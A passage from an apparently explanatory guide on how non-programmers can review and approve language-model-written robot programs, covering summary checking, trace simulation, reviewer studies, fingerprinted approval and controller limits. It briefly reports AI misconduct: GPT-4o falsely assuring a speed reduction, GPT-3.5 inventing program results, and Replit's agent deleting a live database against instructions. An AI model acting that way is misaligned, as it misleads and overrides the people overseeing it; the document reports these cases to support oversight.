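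The English version of a rule can still differ from the formula behind it. One example in *VeriPlan* states that a robot will keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula next to it contains a stray "not", so the "until" condition is met as soon as the battery is not dead. A user who read only the English would have no reason to object. For important rules, an engineer should write and test the formula once, and the reviewer should choose only the numbers.

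VeriPlan also let users set how strictly each rule applied. The system was less likely to check a rule with a low setting, and breaking it did not invalidate the plan. In a hospital scenario, one participant gave a 70% setting to a rule against patients travelling without an escort, explaining, "I was trying to negotiate". This flexibility suits planning a dinner party, but users should not be able to loosen a robot's speed limit.

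### Checking the motion itself

In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a misleading assurance that it had reduced the speed, citing the command `lib.reduce_speed(25)`. Comparing the text with the code might not have exposed the problem, because a checker that found this command in the code would pass the sentence. Only the simulated motion could show whether the arm was slow enough.

Their system, RoboCritics, runs five checks on the execution trace. The joint-speed check works as follows. The trace records the angles of the robot's joints at each moment, and the software uses them to work out where each section of the arm was. It then divides the distance that a point on the section moved by the time between the two records:

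*v* = distance moved ÷ time taken

A point that moves 24 mm in 20 milliseconds has a speed of 0.024 m ÷ 0.020 s = 1.2 m/s. The check gives a warning above the recommended 1 m/s and an error above the robot's maximum speed. Despite its name, it measures how fast parts of the arm travel, not how fast the joints turn. It covers each section of the arm, so it can catch an elbow that swings quickly while the gripper moves slowly. The tray program would trigger a warning whatever its summary contained.

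The other checks look for collisions, gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand, fast movements in the direction the gripper's fingers point, and motion that takes up too much space.

Kim and colleagues compared these checks with simply putting the safety rules in GPT-4o's instructions. Each check contributed up to two points, for a maximum of ten:

| Task | Rules in the instructions | Checks on the trace |
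|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.7 |

The comparison is small and biased towards the trace checks in two ways. The scores came from the same checks that guided the model's corrections. The model also made five attempts at each task with the trace checks, but with rules alone it stopped after two or three because it judged the program finished. That early stopping is still a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own program is safe. Neither method removed the places where the arm could trap a hand.

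In a separate study with 18 people, those who had the trace checks produced programs that scored about 1.2 points higher on each of the first two tasks. The difference on the third task was larger (1.7 points) but not statistically significant.

Trace checks depend on what the simulation includes. RoboCritics used a fixed scene and simple gripping commands, so an ordinary run would not include a greasy part that keeps slipping. A trace can also contain more than the robot's positions. In the RobotStudio simulations, the software read error logs, signals and the positions of objects, which could show that the gripper had closed on nothing or that a part had fallen.

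The checks can find a failure only if someone creates it first. For the tray program, an engineer should simulate a part that slips out of the gripper every time, and end the test if the robot returns to the part more than a set number of times. In a second run, a part should fall halfway to the bin, to see whether the program finishes as if nothing had happened.

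## What non-programmers catch and miss

A summary can pass every check and still lead to a bad approval if the reviewer doesn't recognise the fault it describes. According to the fuller tray summary, the robot keeps trying a slipping part until someone presses stop. An operator could read that as persistence and approve the program.

The robot studies by Schroder, Ge and their colleagues did not count how many planted faults people caught. The better measurements come from business data analysis, short puzzle programs, a capture-the-flag game and database queries, so everything below about robots is extrapolated from those fields.

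### Marketing staff and corrected explanations

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten people who had few of the usual reasons for missing a fault. All had degrees, worked in marketing, sales or business development, and used marketing data at work at least once a month. None had professional experience of programming or data science. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran code for eight analysis tasks, using 27 weeks of data from an imaginary television company, and then explained its methods and results.

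The researchers checked each explanation against the code and corrected the explanation by hand where necessary to make it faithful, thorough and readable. Participants saw only the explanation. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and then list its shortcomings, including missing steps. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

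The group found 79 flaws, and nearly three-quarters of them involved data science, so a lack of technical training did not stop people from criticising technical choices. But nobody could have relied on them. Many flaws came to the attention of only one person, and all ten people missed some of the safety-critical ones. (In this study, a safety-critical flaw is one that could lead to a bad business decision.)

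Some of the misses are surprising. One task called for new variables that would help predict sales, and nobody named the useful ones the model had left out. In another, the model looked for the best marketing settings only within the ranges the company had already tried, and no one raised the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before. Most participants also didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, which marketers know is important.

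In each case, the fault was something missing. Virk and Liu found that participants noticed wrong statements more often than missing ones. Operators may therefore miss two of the tray program's three original defects, the lack of a limit on attempts and the lack of a grip check. The sentence "It does not check that the gripper is holding anything" is worth including because it gives the operator a statement to react to, although the experiment did not test whether such sentences help.

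Participants also tended to judge the method as a whole. One explanation described a comparison of two forecasting models and reported an error of about 134 million, in units few people could interpret. A marketing associate found no obvious deficiencies and thought comparing the models "seemed to be a productive idea". An operator reviews the tray program in much the same way when they decide that picking up parts and putting them in a bin sounds sensible.

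### Steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the model's decisions because those decisions were buried in paragraphs, or because readers couldn't think of anything else the model might have done. They tested both ideas with 18 new participants. Each person judged four explanations that set out the method in separate steps, and four that also gave two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

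The new layout made a substantial difference to only one flaw. For that flaw, the task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the model had tried only $1,000.

| Explanation | People who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This flaw was fairly obvious, since the request gave a range and the method used a single number. The groups were also tiny. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 about 13% of the time. Using separate steps in a robot summary makes sense and takes no extra effort, but 8 of 9 is close to a best case.

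The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, people who saw only the steps found more flaws. On four others, people who also saw alternatives found the most, but not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to, so the extra text may simply have made them think harder. Many alternatives were technical, such as a different formula for measuring the error. An operator can't judge that or a different method of planning the arm's path, but could judge "After a failed grip, the robot could stop and call someone instead".

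Some people used the alternatives well and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. A site therefore shouldn't assume that its most senior operator is its best reviewer.

### Plain text against Python

The operator would not necessarily do better with the code. In *Hints Help Finding and Fixing Bugs Differently*, Rawal, Pădurean and colleagues (2024) gave faulty programs to 753 people online. On average, participants had about one year of programming experience in the previous five years and rated their Python skills at 2.4 out of 10. Some saw the program in Python, and others saw a careful description of it in ordinary English, without terms such as "loop" and "variable".

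The programs did small jobs, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list. One was supposed to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it rejected every word with an odd number of letters.

Each participant first worked out what a correct program would produce from a given input, which showed whether they understood the task. They then answered three multiple-choice questions about what the faulty program would produce, where the fault was, and which change would fix it. Someone who guessed every answer would get 30.5% right on average.

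Without hints, people who understood the task scored about 55% with text and 42% with Python. People who misunderstood it did no better than guessing in either format.

These scores include lucky guesses. Suppose that people either know an answer or pick one at random, and that *k* is the share of answers they know. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.305.

The share of answers that people knew, *k*, is about 0.36 for an accuracy of 55.3% and about 0.17 for 42.4%. On this rough model, plain text doubled that share, but people still didn't know almost two-thirds of the answers.

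Rawal and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of text. It may help beginners by removing unfamiliar symbols, or it may force readers to go through every detail, whereas the names in a program let them guess what it does. The researchers' early analysis by skill level gives some support to the first explanation. If the second is right, a short summary could lose part of the benefit, because it also lets people skip the details.

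Some participants also received a hint, which was either a pair of test cases (one that worked and one that failed), a description of the underlying problem, or the exact change needed. With Python, hints raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for people who understood the task and 10 for those who didn't. With text, hints overall did not significantly improve accuracy, although people who understood the task reached correct answers faster. But stating the exact change raised accuracy by 11 points for confused readers of text. Describing the underlying problem raised it by 19 points for confused readers of Python.

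Someone reviewing a robot program can't normally be given such hints, because whoever writes one has already found the fault. The nearest equivalent is an automatic warning that describes an underlying problem, such as "There is no maximum number of repeats". A fixed rule can produce this warning without anyone knowing whether the program is faulty.

### How both results can hold

Rawal and colleagues compared text with code, while everyone in the business study read text. People can be better at finding faults in plain language than in Python and still miss most of them.

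The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the larger study, people knew that the program was faulty and chose from three or four possible answers. The text covered every step of a short program with a precisely defined job, and the fault was somewhere in that text. The marketing staff had to come up with the faults themselves, for open-ended requests such as explaining why sales peaked on certain dates. With such requests, the fault can be an omission, such as a missing holiday, that a reviewer can't point to in the explanation.

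The tray operator is more like the marketing staff, with no list of possible faults and no way to be sure the program has any. However, the operator knows the job well, and in the larger study only people who understood the task scored above chance without a hint. A site should therefore find out whether a reviewer knows what the robot is supposed to do before asking them to judge how it does the job. This matters most when someone other than the reviewer wrote the request.

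### Approving a set of rules

With VeriPlan and similar systems, people approve rules instead of a whole program. In *STL* (short for "signal temporal logic"), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge such rules. Most of the 62 participants came from a pool of public volunteers, and 13 were familiar with this kind of formal logic.

Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting layout and a set of rules for blue's movements, then chose one of three answers:

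- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Blue could follow the rules and still lose.

They earned extra money for each correct answer, and the best performer earned a further $25.

On average, participants got 45% right, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some cases showed the rules as formulas, some as a decision tree, and others as indented lines of English in which words replaced every symbol. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. So people may understand every line of a literal translation, such as the eight-step version of the tray program, without working out what the lines allow together.

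Participants were also biased towards approving. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were sound, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, even though a single losing plan would make the rules unsafe.

An operator can make this mistake with the tray program by imagining only a run in which every grip holds.

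Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so confidence was little help in spotting the wrong ones. Those familiar with formal logic tended to score better, but they were also highly confident whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer who feels sure about a program may have stopped checking it after the first successful run.

A grid game is much simpler than a physical robot, and a wrong approval in the study could not hurt anyone. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the 45% figure applies to real robots. They suggest showing people examples of what the rules allow, or asking them to pick the sound set of rules from several. Either would make it harder to approve rules by default. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues followed this up in "STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)" (2024), where they tried to improve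 people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method.

### Correcting a program through its explanation

A reviewer who finds a fault may also want to explain how to correct it. In *IntelliExplain*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) studied this with 20 undergraduates who were new to programming. Nearly all had taken an introductory Python course, but 18 had no database experience. They had up to five minutes for each of ten database queries and ten Python problems. GPT-3.5's initial code was wrong for all of them.

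Ten students used an ordinary chat. The others used IntelliExplain, which briefly explains the code, shows the result of running it, and then asks for corrections in plain language. For a database query, the explanation is a question the code would answer. For Python, it is a short summary of the program's logic.

| | Ordinary chat | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct database queries | 10.3% | 21.9% |
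| Correct Python programs | 26.4% | 51.8% |

IntelliExplain roughly doubled the success rates, although part of the gain may come from the results of running the code, which the other group didn't see. For the Python problems, most of the students who used it checked those results first and turned to the explanation when something looked wrong. A reviewer who has only a summary can't check the results first.

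The researchers also examined the first explanation for each problem. All 20 described the code accurately, but the error was detectable in only five of the ten explanations of queries and seven of the ten for Python. They then examined 60 more explanations of faulty code and found only one that was inaccurate. Among the accurate ones, the error was detectable in about half of the explanations of queries and two-thirds of those for Python.

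In one example, a user wanted to know how many different left-handed players had won matches at a tennis championship. The explanation restated the question as a count of left-handed winners and added "but their opponents were not left-handed". Anyone who compared the two questions could see that the model had added a condition. A robot summary could also begin by restating the job, which would help to expose actions that nobody asked for. The restatement wouldn't reveal a wrong speed if the request didn't mention speed.

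The students who used the ordinary chat had to find their own ways to understand the code. They asked for a complete explanation in more than 85% of conversations, and half of the ten students later said that these explanations were too long or complicated. In about a third of conversations, they asked the model to go through the program as if running it. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a made-up final result that matched what the program was supposed to produce, which often misled the students who relied on it.

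Current models are much better at following code, but a robot's behaviour also depends on details such as what `next_part()` does after a failed grip. An operator who asks a chatbot "What happens if a part slips?" could get an answer that sounds sensible but describes a different program. A simulation, or an engineer who has read the command documentation, is a safer source.

Some IntelliExplain users overlooked small differences between successive explanations and so gave wrong corrections. Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting what has changed. For a robot program, the list of changed lines can also be used for this.

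### Explanations that people like or ignore

People often prefer a clear explanation even when it doesn't improve their work. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, asked 103 people with Python experience to repair one short faulty program each. They saw either the standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a small language model: a short, practical one or a longer one with more explanation. Participants rated the short version in particular as easier to read and less demanding than the standard message. But neither version produced a statistically significant improvement in repairs:

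| Programs repaired | Standard message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled (38 people) | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| More skilled (65 people) | 68% | 82% | 90% |

The study was too small to rule out a benefit from the longer explanation, especially for the more skilled people. The less skilled group, who are closer to lay reviewers, did slightly worse with it than with the standard message. Good ratings can't replace a count of the faults people find.

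A summary also can't help reviewers who don't read it. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people, mostly data journalists, make interactive maps with three tools, including GitHub Copilot running GPT-5. When Copilot summarized its edits in plain language and gave instructions for finding errors, participants largely ignored both and relied mainly on the map to judge whether the program was right.

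That didn't always work. In another of the tools, a programmer with 15 years of experience asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' percentage lead. The model coloured it by total votes instead, and the programmer didn't notice because the map looked plausible. A simulation of the tray program would look just as plausible if every grip succeeded.

Someone whose job is to approve a program might read more carefully than these people, who were trying to finish a map. Even so, it would be unwise to put the warnings in a panel that the operator has to open.

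### Trust explains only part of it

People who assume that a computer is right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, have little reason to look for faults. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, list this bias among the reasons why 32 beginning programmers struggled to understand code from a language model. When asked to predict what the code would produce, the students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Explanations can increase such trust. Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which even incorrect explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations.

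Virk and Liu warned participants on every task that the AI makes mistakes, asked directly for faults and offered money for finding them, but people still missed important ones. Participants had trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar technical description, and some showed little interest in its details. A permanent banner saying "AI can make mistakes" would not address either problem.

### Combining the two stages

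A fault gets past the reviewer if the summary doesn't reveal it, or if the summary reveals it but the reviewer doesn't notice. If *s* is the share of faults missing from the summary and *r* is the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer misses, the total share that passes is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

As an illustration, take *s* as 14.7%, the share of deliberate changes to puzzle programs that GPT-5.2's summaries failed to reveal. For *r*, take the three results for the pricing flaw:

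| Reviewer misses | Faults that pass | If the summary revealed every fault |
|---|---|---|
| Half, as with paragraphs | 0.147 + 0.853 × 1/2 ≈ 57% | 50% |
| One in nine, as with separate steps | 0.147 + 0.853 × 1/9 ≈ 24% | 11% |
| Five in nine, as with added alternatives | 0.147 + 0.853 × 5/9 ≈ 62% | 56% |

If a reviewer misses half the faults that a summary shows, a perfect summary would reduce the share of all faults missed only from 57% to 50%. Helping that reviewer miss only one in nine would reduce it to 24%, even with the imperfect summary. Improving the summaries would make more difference once reviewers are good at using them.

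These totals are not reliable error rates for robot programs, because the two inputs come from unrelated experiments and the reviewer figures are based on a single flaw that was easier to spot than most. The 14.7% is probably also too low for this purpose, because the person who judged those summaries had two texts to compare.

A program with several defects is even harder to review. Suppose each of the tray program's three original defects has a 57% chance of getting past the operator, independently of the others. The operator would then catch at least one about 81% of the time, but all three only about 8% of the time. If the operator noticed only one, the program could come back with that defect corrected and the other two still in it.

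### Questions for the tray program

The usual approval screen asks something like "Does this look right?", which invites the operator to imagine a successful run and say yes. Questions about particular events are more promising, because they draw attention to things that a program may leave out. For the original tray program, the questions and correct answers could be:

| Question | Correct answer |
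|---|---|
| What is the fastest the robot moves, and when? | 1.2 m/s, on the way to the bin. The site limit is 1.0 m/s. |
| What happens if a part slips? | The robot goes to the bin with an empty gripper, then comes back and tries the same part again. |
| What if that part slips every time? | The robot keeps trying until someone presses stop. |
| What happens if a part falls on the way to the bin? | The robot carries on and finishes normally, leaving the part where it fell. |
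| What could the part hit as it leaves the tray? | Possibly the rim, because the program doesn't lift the part clear first. |
| What happens if the bin is full or missing? | The robot opens the gripper anyway. |
| What does the program do if someone reaches in? | Nothing. Any protection has to come from the robot's controller or the site's safety equipment. |

Before reading the summary, the operator should say what the robot is supposed to do and what it must never do. They then read the summary and answer the questions before seeing the correct answers. For example, an operator who answers the second question with "It picks the part up again" has assumed that the robot notices the slip, and seeing the correct answer would fix that mistake.

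Each answer about what the robot will do needs a second question: "Is that acceptable here?" A dropped part may not matter if the tray holds plastic caps, but it would with glass vials. The operator is usually better placed to judge this than the engineer.

It also helps to ask reviewers an open question about what they expected the robot to do that the summary doesn't mention. An operator who has emptied trays by hand for years may say that they would set a greasy part aside after two or three attempts. No list written in advance will cover every such habit.

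For an edited program, the operator should also say what has changed since the last approved version and whether they asked for the change. If the operator can't decide whether a behaviour is acceptable, it may help to show them two versions of the program side by side, such as one that retries forever and one that stops after three attempts, and ask which should run.

Nobody has yet tested these questions on people who approve robot programs. A site can do so by giving its reviewers a mix of sound and faulty programs without saying which are which. The mix needs sound programs because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. Many of the planted faults should be missing checks, since people are most likely to overlook those. The site should interpret the results cautiously, because a reviewer who catches all 20 of 20 faults could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

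## Approval, and what to do when summary and code disagree

A reviewer who answers every question correctly has still approved only a summary of the program the robot runs. The summary can be wrong about the program, someone can change the program after the review, and a taller box can change the robot's motion even when the summary and program stay the same. The approval therefore has to apply to one exact version of the program, and the site needs a plan for when the summary and code differ.

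### The approval procedure

This procedure is a proposal built from the evidence so far, not an established standard.

1. **Freeze the program.** An engineer saves the code with every setting that affects the motion: the command library, named speeds and positions, the tool centre point, the payload and the controller's safety settings. Nobody edits the saved copy after this, and neither does the language model.
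2. **Produce the summary from the frozen copy and check it.** An explanation the model wrote for an earlier draft doesn't count. Software compares the text with the code, and an engineer simulates the program, including the failures that matter for the job.
3. **Put the review questions.** A wrong answer means that the summary is unclear or the behaviour is surprising, and either is a reason to pause.
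4. **Record the decision** with a fingerprint of the frozen copy.
5. **Run only that version.** The software that starts the robot recalculates the fingerprint each time and refuses to start if it differs from the one on record.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, and changing `1.2` to `1.3` in the tray program would produce a completely different fingerprint. The chance that two different files share a fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A matching fingerprint proves only that the program is the one somebody approved, so a dangerous program will also match if it was approved.

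The fingerprint must cover the settings as well as the code. If it covered only the eight lines of the tray program, someone could move the stored position `BIN` by half a metre and the check would still pass. Some controllers, including those from Universal Robots, display a checksum of their safety settings, and the record can include this checksum.

The record for a corrected tray program might look like this invented example:

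```
Program:      empty tray, version 4
Fingerprint:  3f9a61c0... (64 characters)
Summary:      version 4, checked by the cell engineer
Approved by:  day-shift operator, for cell 2 only
Conditions:   plastic caps; bin in place; nobody inside the yellow line
Limit:        1.0 m/s, enforced by the controller
```

The operator never has to read the fingerprint. The system can either show "approved version" on the screen or block the program from starting. A dismissible warning is a much weaker safeguard, because someone with a full tray and a late order will dismiss it.

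A frozen program can still work well. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent practise eight tasks in simulation and then froze the programs. They ran the tested code unchanged on four real robots, with no language model involved, and it succeeded in 80% of 280 trials. In the 56 or so trials that failed, the program could not rewrite itself to recover. At a site with a lay reviewer, it is usually better for a robot in that position to stop and call someone than to rewrite its program.

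### Who should judge what

| Question | Who or what should settle it |
|---|---|
| Is this the job we want done, and what counts as finished? | Lay reviewer |
| Are these the right objects, in the right place, at the right time of day? | Lay reviewer |
| Who might come near, including visitors and patients? | Lay reviewer |
| Is a dropped or skipped part acceptable here? | Lay reviewer |
| What speed and force are safe with those people nearby? | Engineer, by measurement, then an enforced limit |
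| Can the arm reach every position without hitting anything? | Engineer, with a simulation |
| Does the summary match the code? | Engineer, with checking software |

The question of what counts as finished is worth asking, even when it seems too simple. Sun and colleagues based the success test for each of eight tasks on the final state of one human demonstration, then had a person confirm it. The person changed only one test, for a task that involved lifting a box and keeping it upright. But the team also found that under a loosely worded test, a program that knocked the box flat scored 100%, a result that anyone who packs boxes for a living would have objected to.

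The approval screen should not ask an operator to confirm that "1.2 m/s is safe", because the engineer learns nothing new from a yes. The operator can still reject a speed as too fast for the room.

For homes, Andrao and colleagues recommend that software flag any generated program that controls equipment such as alarms or heating, and require both the user's confirmation and a caregiver's review. A caregiver may know, for example, that someone in the house sleepwalks. The caregiver's review helps less when the summary is false, because both people read the same false sentence.

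### A sentence in the summary protects no one

A robot's controller executes only the code. If the summary states a speed below 1.0 m/s but the code sets 1.2 m/s, the arm will try to move at 1.2 m/s.

The best-documented accidents of this type happened in radiotherapy, long before language models. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed two that occurred in Tyler, Texas, in 1986 with the Therac-25, a software-controlled treatment machine. In both, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the software had missed the correction while it was setting up the machine. When the operator started the beam, the patient received a massive overdose. Both patients died. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings were inconsistent.

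In a more recent case from business software, the investor Jason Lemkin relied on an instruction that nothing enforced. In July 2025 he told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, and it deleted a live database anyway. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that the safety of live data would depend less on whether the agent followed instructions.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) ranks safety measures similarly. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise them by design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the risks that remain, which is the category a summary belongs to.

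### Turning "never faster than 1.0 m/s" into a limit

An engineer could put the limit in the tray program itself, for example by changing 1.2 to 0.9. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) reports that a similar change, one line of code capping the carrying speed, stopped a bowl held by its rim from slipping during fast carries. But a limit in the program lasts only until the model writes the next version, while a limit in the controller applies to every program, including future ones.

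To set it, the engineer has to make the sentence more precise:

- **Which part of the robot?** The elbow can move faster than the gripper, and a long part can swing faster than either. The limit should cover all of them, as far as the controller allows.
- **What happens at the limit?** Some controllers can slow the arm to stay below it, and a safety function will normally stop the arm if it goes over.
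- **Who can change it?** Only someone responsible for safety, with a password, and never the generated program.
- **Does it work?** The engineer clears the area, runs a program that asks for 1.2 m/s, and measures the result.

Suppose someone runs the original tray program. If the controller stops the arm, it will do so on the first trip to the bin, with a part in the gripper. This is safe, but the job can't finish until somebody corrects the code. If the controller slows the arm instead, the job will run, but "It carries each part to the bin at 1.2 m/s" will describe only the code, not the motion. The summary should then read "The program sets the speed to 1.2 m/s, but the controller limits it to 1.0 m/s."

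The limit addresses only speed. The program still has no limit on attempts and no grip check, closes the gripper with 60 N, and moves sideways out of the tray. A limit of 1.0 m/s also doesn't make contact harmless. By the same rough spring calculation as before, with 5 kg of moving mass, the peak force on a trapped hand would be about 610 N, well over twice the 250 N in IFA's example for the back of the hand.

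The arm also needs room to stop. If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows the arm at 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels

1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0² ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.2 m

before it is still. These values are only illustrative, but the distance is never zero, so a site where people can reach the arm may need a lower limit or a fence.

Engineers can enforce some other sentences in the summary. For "It tries each part at most three times", they can put a counter inside `next_part()`, where the generated program can't remove it. For "It checks the grip", they can make `close_gripper()` stop the robot when the gripper's sensor detects nothing. Many controllers can also keep the arm out of a defined zone. No controller can enforce "It throws away only the damaged parts", because that depends on what counts as damaged, so the reviewer has to use their own judgement and a trial with real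 parts to check it.

### When someone finds a divergence

The immediate response is the same whatever the cause. Someone stops the robot without dropping a load or trapping a person, and blocks that version from starting again. An engineer saves the program, settings, summary and execution trace before anyone edits them.

When the summary and code disagree, the reviewer has approved the behaviour described in the summary. Even if the program has run for weeks without trouble, the site should either change the code to match what the reviewer approved, or correct the summary and ask for a new decision. The engineer also has to find out what caused the mismatch, because the same cause may have affected other programs.

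### A wrong statement

The original tray summary gave the arm's speed as 0.8 m/s, but the arm carries parts at 1.2 m/s. The model may have mistaken the default speed for the only speed, or the template for `set_speed` may have been badly worded. Either way, the arm carries parts 50% faster than the operator expects, so someone who steps past it has less time to move away.

The clearest warning sign is a number in the execution trace that is higher than any number in the summary. A person watching the robot may also notice that one leg of the trip is faster than the others. The approval screen may show no sign of the problem, because "It moves at 0.8 m/s" is clear and plausible.

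If a template caused the error, the engineer should correct the template, regenerate every summary that used it, and suspend the programs they describe until someone has compared the old and new summaries. If a language model caused it, the model has probably made similar mistakes in other summaries, so the engineer should recheck the speeds and forces in those too. People can also falsify summaries, so whoever supplies a program should not be the only one to check its summary.

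### An omission

The tray summary didn't mention that the program has no grip check, either because no line of code shows the omission or because the writer considered it unimportant. Without that check, someone can slip on a dropped part, and the arm can keep returning to the same greasy part all night.

Simple counts can reveal both problems. If the tray held 40 parts and the bin contains 39, one is missing, whatever the program reported. Other signs are repeated trips to the same position and operators asking, "Why did it do that?" The site should log these questions even when nothing broke, because each one shows that the code did something a person didn't expect.

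The reviewer decides whether the behaviour is acceptable, and the engineer changes the code if it isn't. The engineer should also add the event to the site's list of likely failures, so that every later summary has to cover it. Adding a sentence to this summary alone would leave the same gap in the next program's summary.

### Code that changes after approval

When a summary and its code disagree, the cause is often ordinary, such as a technician adjusting a speed to meet a target or an update replacing the command library. Some systems, however, are designed to write new code after approval.

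Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas (2024), in *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains*, present one called RoboRepair, which builds on CodeBotler. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a simple program that assumes nothing will go wrong.
2. The robot runs it, while the software records where the robot has been, what it is holding, what it has seen and what people have answered.
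3. If a command fails or a person interrupts, the program stops.
4. The model receives the original request, the earlier programs, the record and the error or interruption, and writes a recovery program that tries not to repeat finished steps.
5. The robot runs the recovery program. If that fails too, the cycle starts again.

In one example, a robot is looking for a backpack in several conference rooms and can't get into room 3. The recovery program skips rooms 1 and 2, which the robot has already searched, and carries on with the rest.

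With GPT-4o, RoboRepair succeeded in 57.2% of attempts at 11 simulated tasks, compared with 16.3% for a version of CodeBotler with error handling. The comparison favours RoboRepair because a person interrupted eight of the tasks with new instructions, which CodeBotler could not use. Still, a site could have good reason to want such a system.

A reviewer can't read all the code in advance, because the initial program deliberately leaves out most edge cases and the model writes code for those only after something has gone wrong. These recovery programs then run without approval. They also tended to include extra steps. When one person turned down a plant that the robot was delivering, a recovery program went on to ask everyone else whether they wanted theirs. The extra questions were harmless, but nobody had requested them.

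RoboRepair alone would not have helped with the original tray program, because a slipping part produces no error there. If the operator interrupted and said "Leave that one", the model would write a new program that skipped the part and might also choose a new speed. The approved summary would still describe the old program.

Newer systems rewrite code more often. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 look at camera images and rewrite a simulated arm's control code every 50 steps, about ten times per task. The system completed 35.1% of 57 tasks, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the code only once. No one could usefully approve ten programs during one short task. The model also saves useful functions in a shared folder for later programs to import, so approved code that uses this folder could later behave differently.

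Some designs are easier to approve because a reviewer can check the recovery steps in advance. When something goes wrong, the system in *DiMuRe* (2026) chooses between reusing a program, running a ready-made recovery skill and asking a model for a new plan. A reviewer could approve the first two options in advance and have the robot call someone instead of asking for a new plan. In *Embodied Turing Machines*, the coding agent writes the recovery into the program beforehand. If a grasp fails, for example, the program measures the object again and tries another angle. In episodes where something went wrong, the program detected the problem in 76% and tried a new method in 34%, so many failures still needed some other response.

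A fingerprint that doesn't match is the warning sign, provided the launcher checks the code every time it changes as well as at the start of the day. With a system like RoboRepair, the response should depend on what the new code can do. If the code only sends a slow delivery robot to a different room, the site might approve a fixed list of commands and places in advance and let the model combine them within enforced limits. If the code controls an arm beside a person, the robot should stop, show what it proposes to do differently, and wait for approval.

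### A different tool, box or table

A robot can do something unexpected even when the summary matches the code and the fingerprint matches the record. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, for example, the taller boxes needed a release setting of 140 mm, but the code used 40 mm. A summary that gave 40 mm would have matched the code.

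Small differences in the scene can make a program fail. On several tasks that Sun and colleagues studied, a program that always worked in a correctly modelled scene failed every time when the simulated table was 2 cm too low. Replacing or adjusting a real table could cause similar trouble, as could a longer gripper finger, a heavier part or a bumped camera.

When a program starts failing after months of working, the failures tend to follow an event on the site, such as a maintenance visit, a change of supplier or a move to another cell. Lay reviewers are well placed to notice this because they often know about changes, such as a new supplier's boxes, before the engineer does.

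The approval record should state the physical conditions it covers, such as "boxes 10 cm tall", and the operator should confirm them at the start of a run. Better still, the robot can measure each object before handling it. In the box simulations, the system later read each box's size from the simulator and used it to calculate the height. A real robot would need a camera or another sensor to get the size. After any change to the tool, the objects or the layout, an engineer should repeat the simulation and then do a slow run with nobody nearby.

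### When a change needs fresh approval

Any mismatch in the fingerprint should stop the program from starting, but not every change needs a full review:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only comments or spacing | Software confirms that the instructions are identical and records the new fingerprint |
| A value within a range the reviewer has already approved | Record it and tell the operator |
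| Any other value, or the order of actions, a loop or a response to a failure | Review the difference |
| A command that several programs share | Check every program that uses it |
| The tool, the objects, the layout or the people nearby | Test again and review the conditions |
| The purpose of the job | Full review |

Changes to shared commands are the easiest to overlook. *RoboRSI* (2026) points out that changing a shared skill also affects tasks unrelated to the failure that prompted the change. If an engineer makes `close_gripper()` squeeze harder for greasy parts, a program that handles glass vials will squeeze harder too.

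A list of changed lines is a good start, but it can hide the effect. Suppose the operator has approved a tray program with a default speed of 0.8 m/s and a speed of 0.9 m/s to the bin, and someone then changes the first line to `set_speed(0.95)`. Only one line differs, yet two moves get faster:

| Move | Approved | New |
|---|---|---|
| To 10 cm above the part | 0.8 m/s | **0.95 m/s** |
| Down onto the part | 0.8 m/s | **0.95 m/s** |
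| To the bin | 0.9 m/s | 0.9 m/s |

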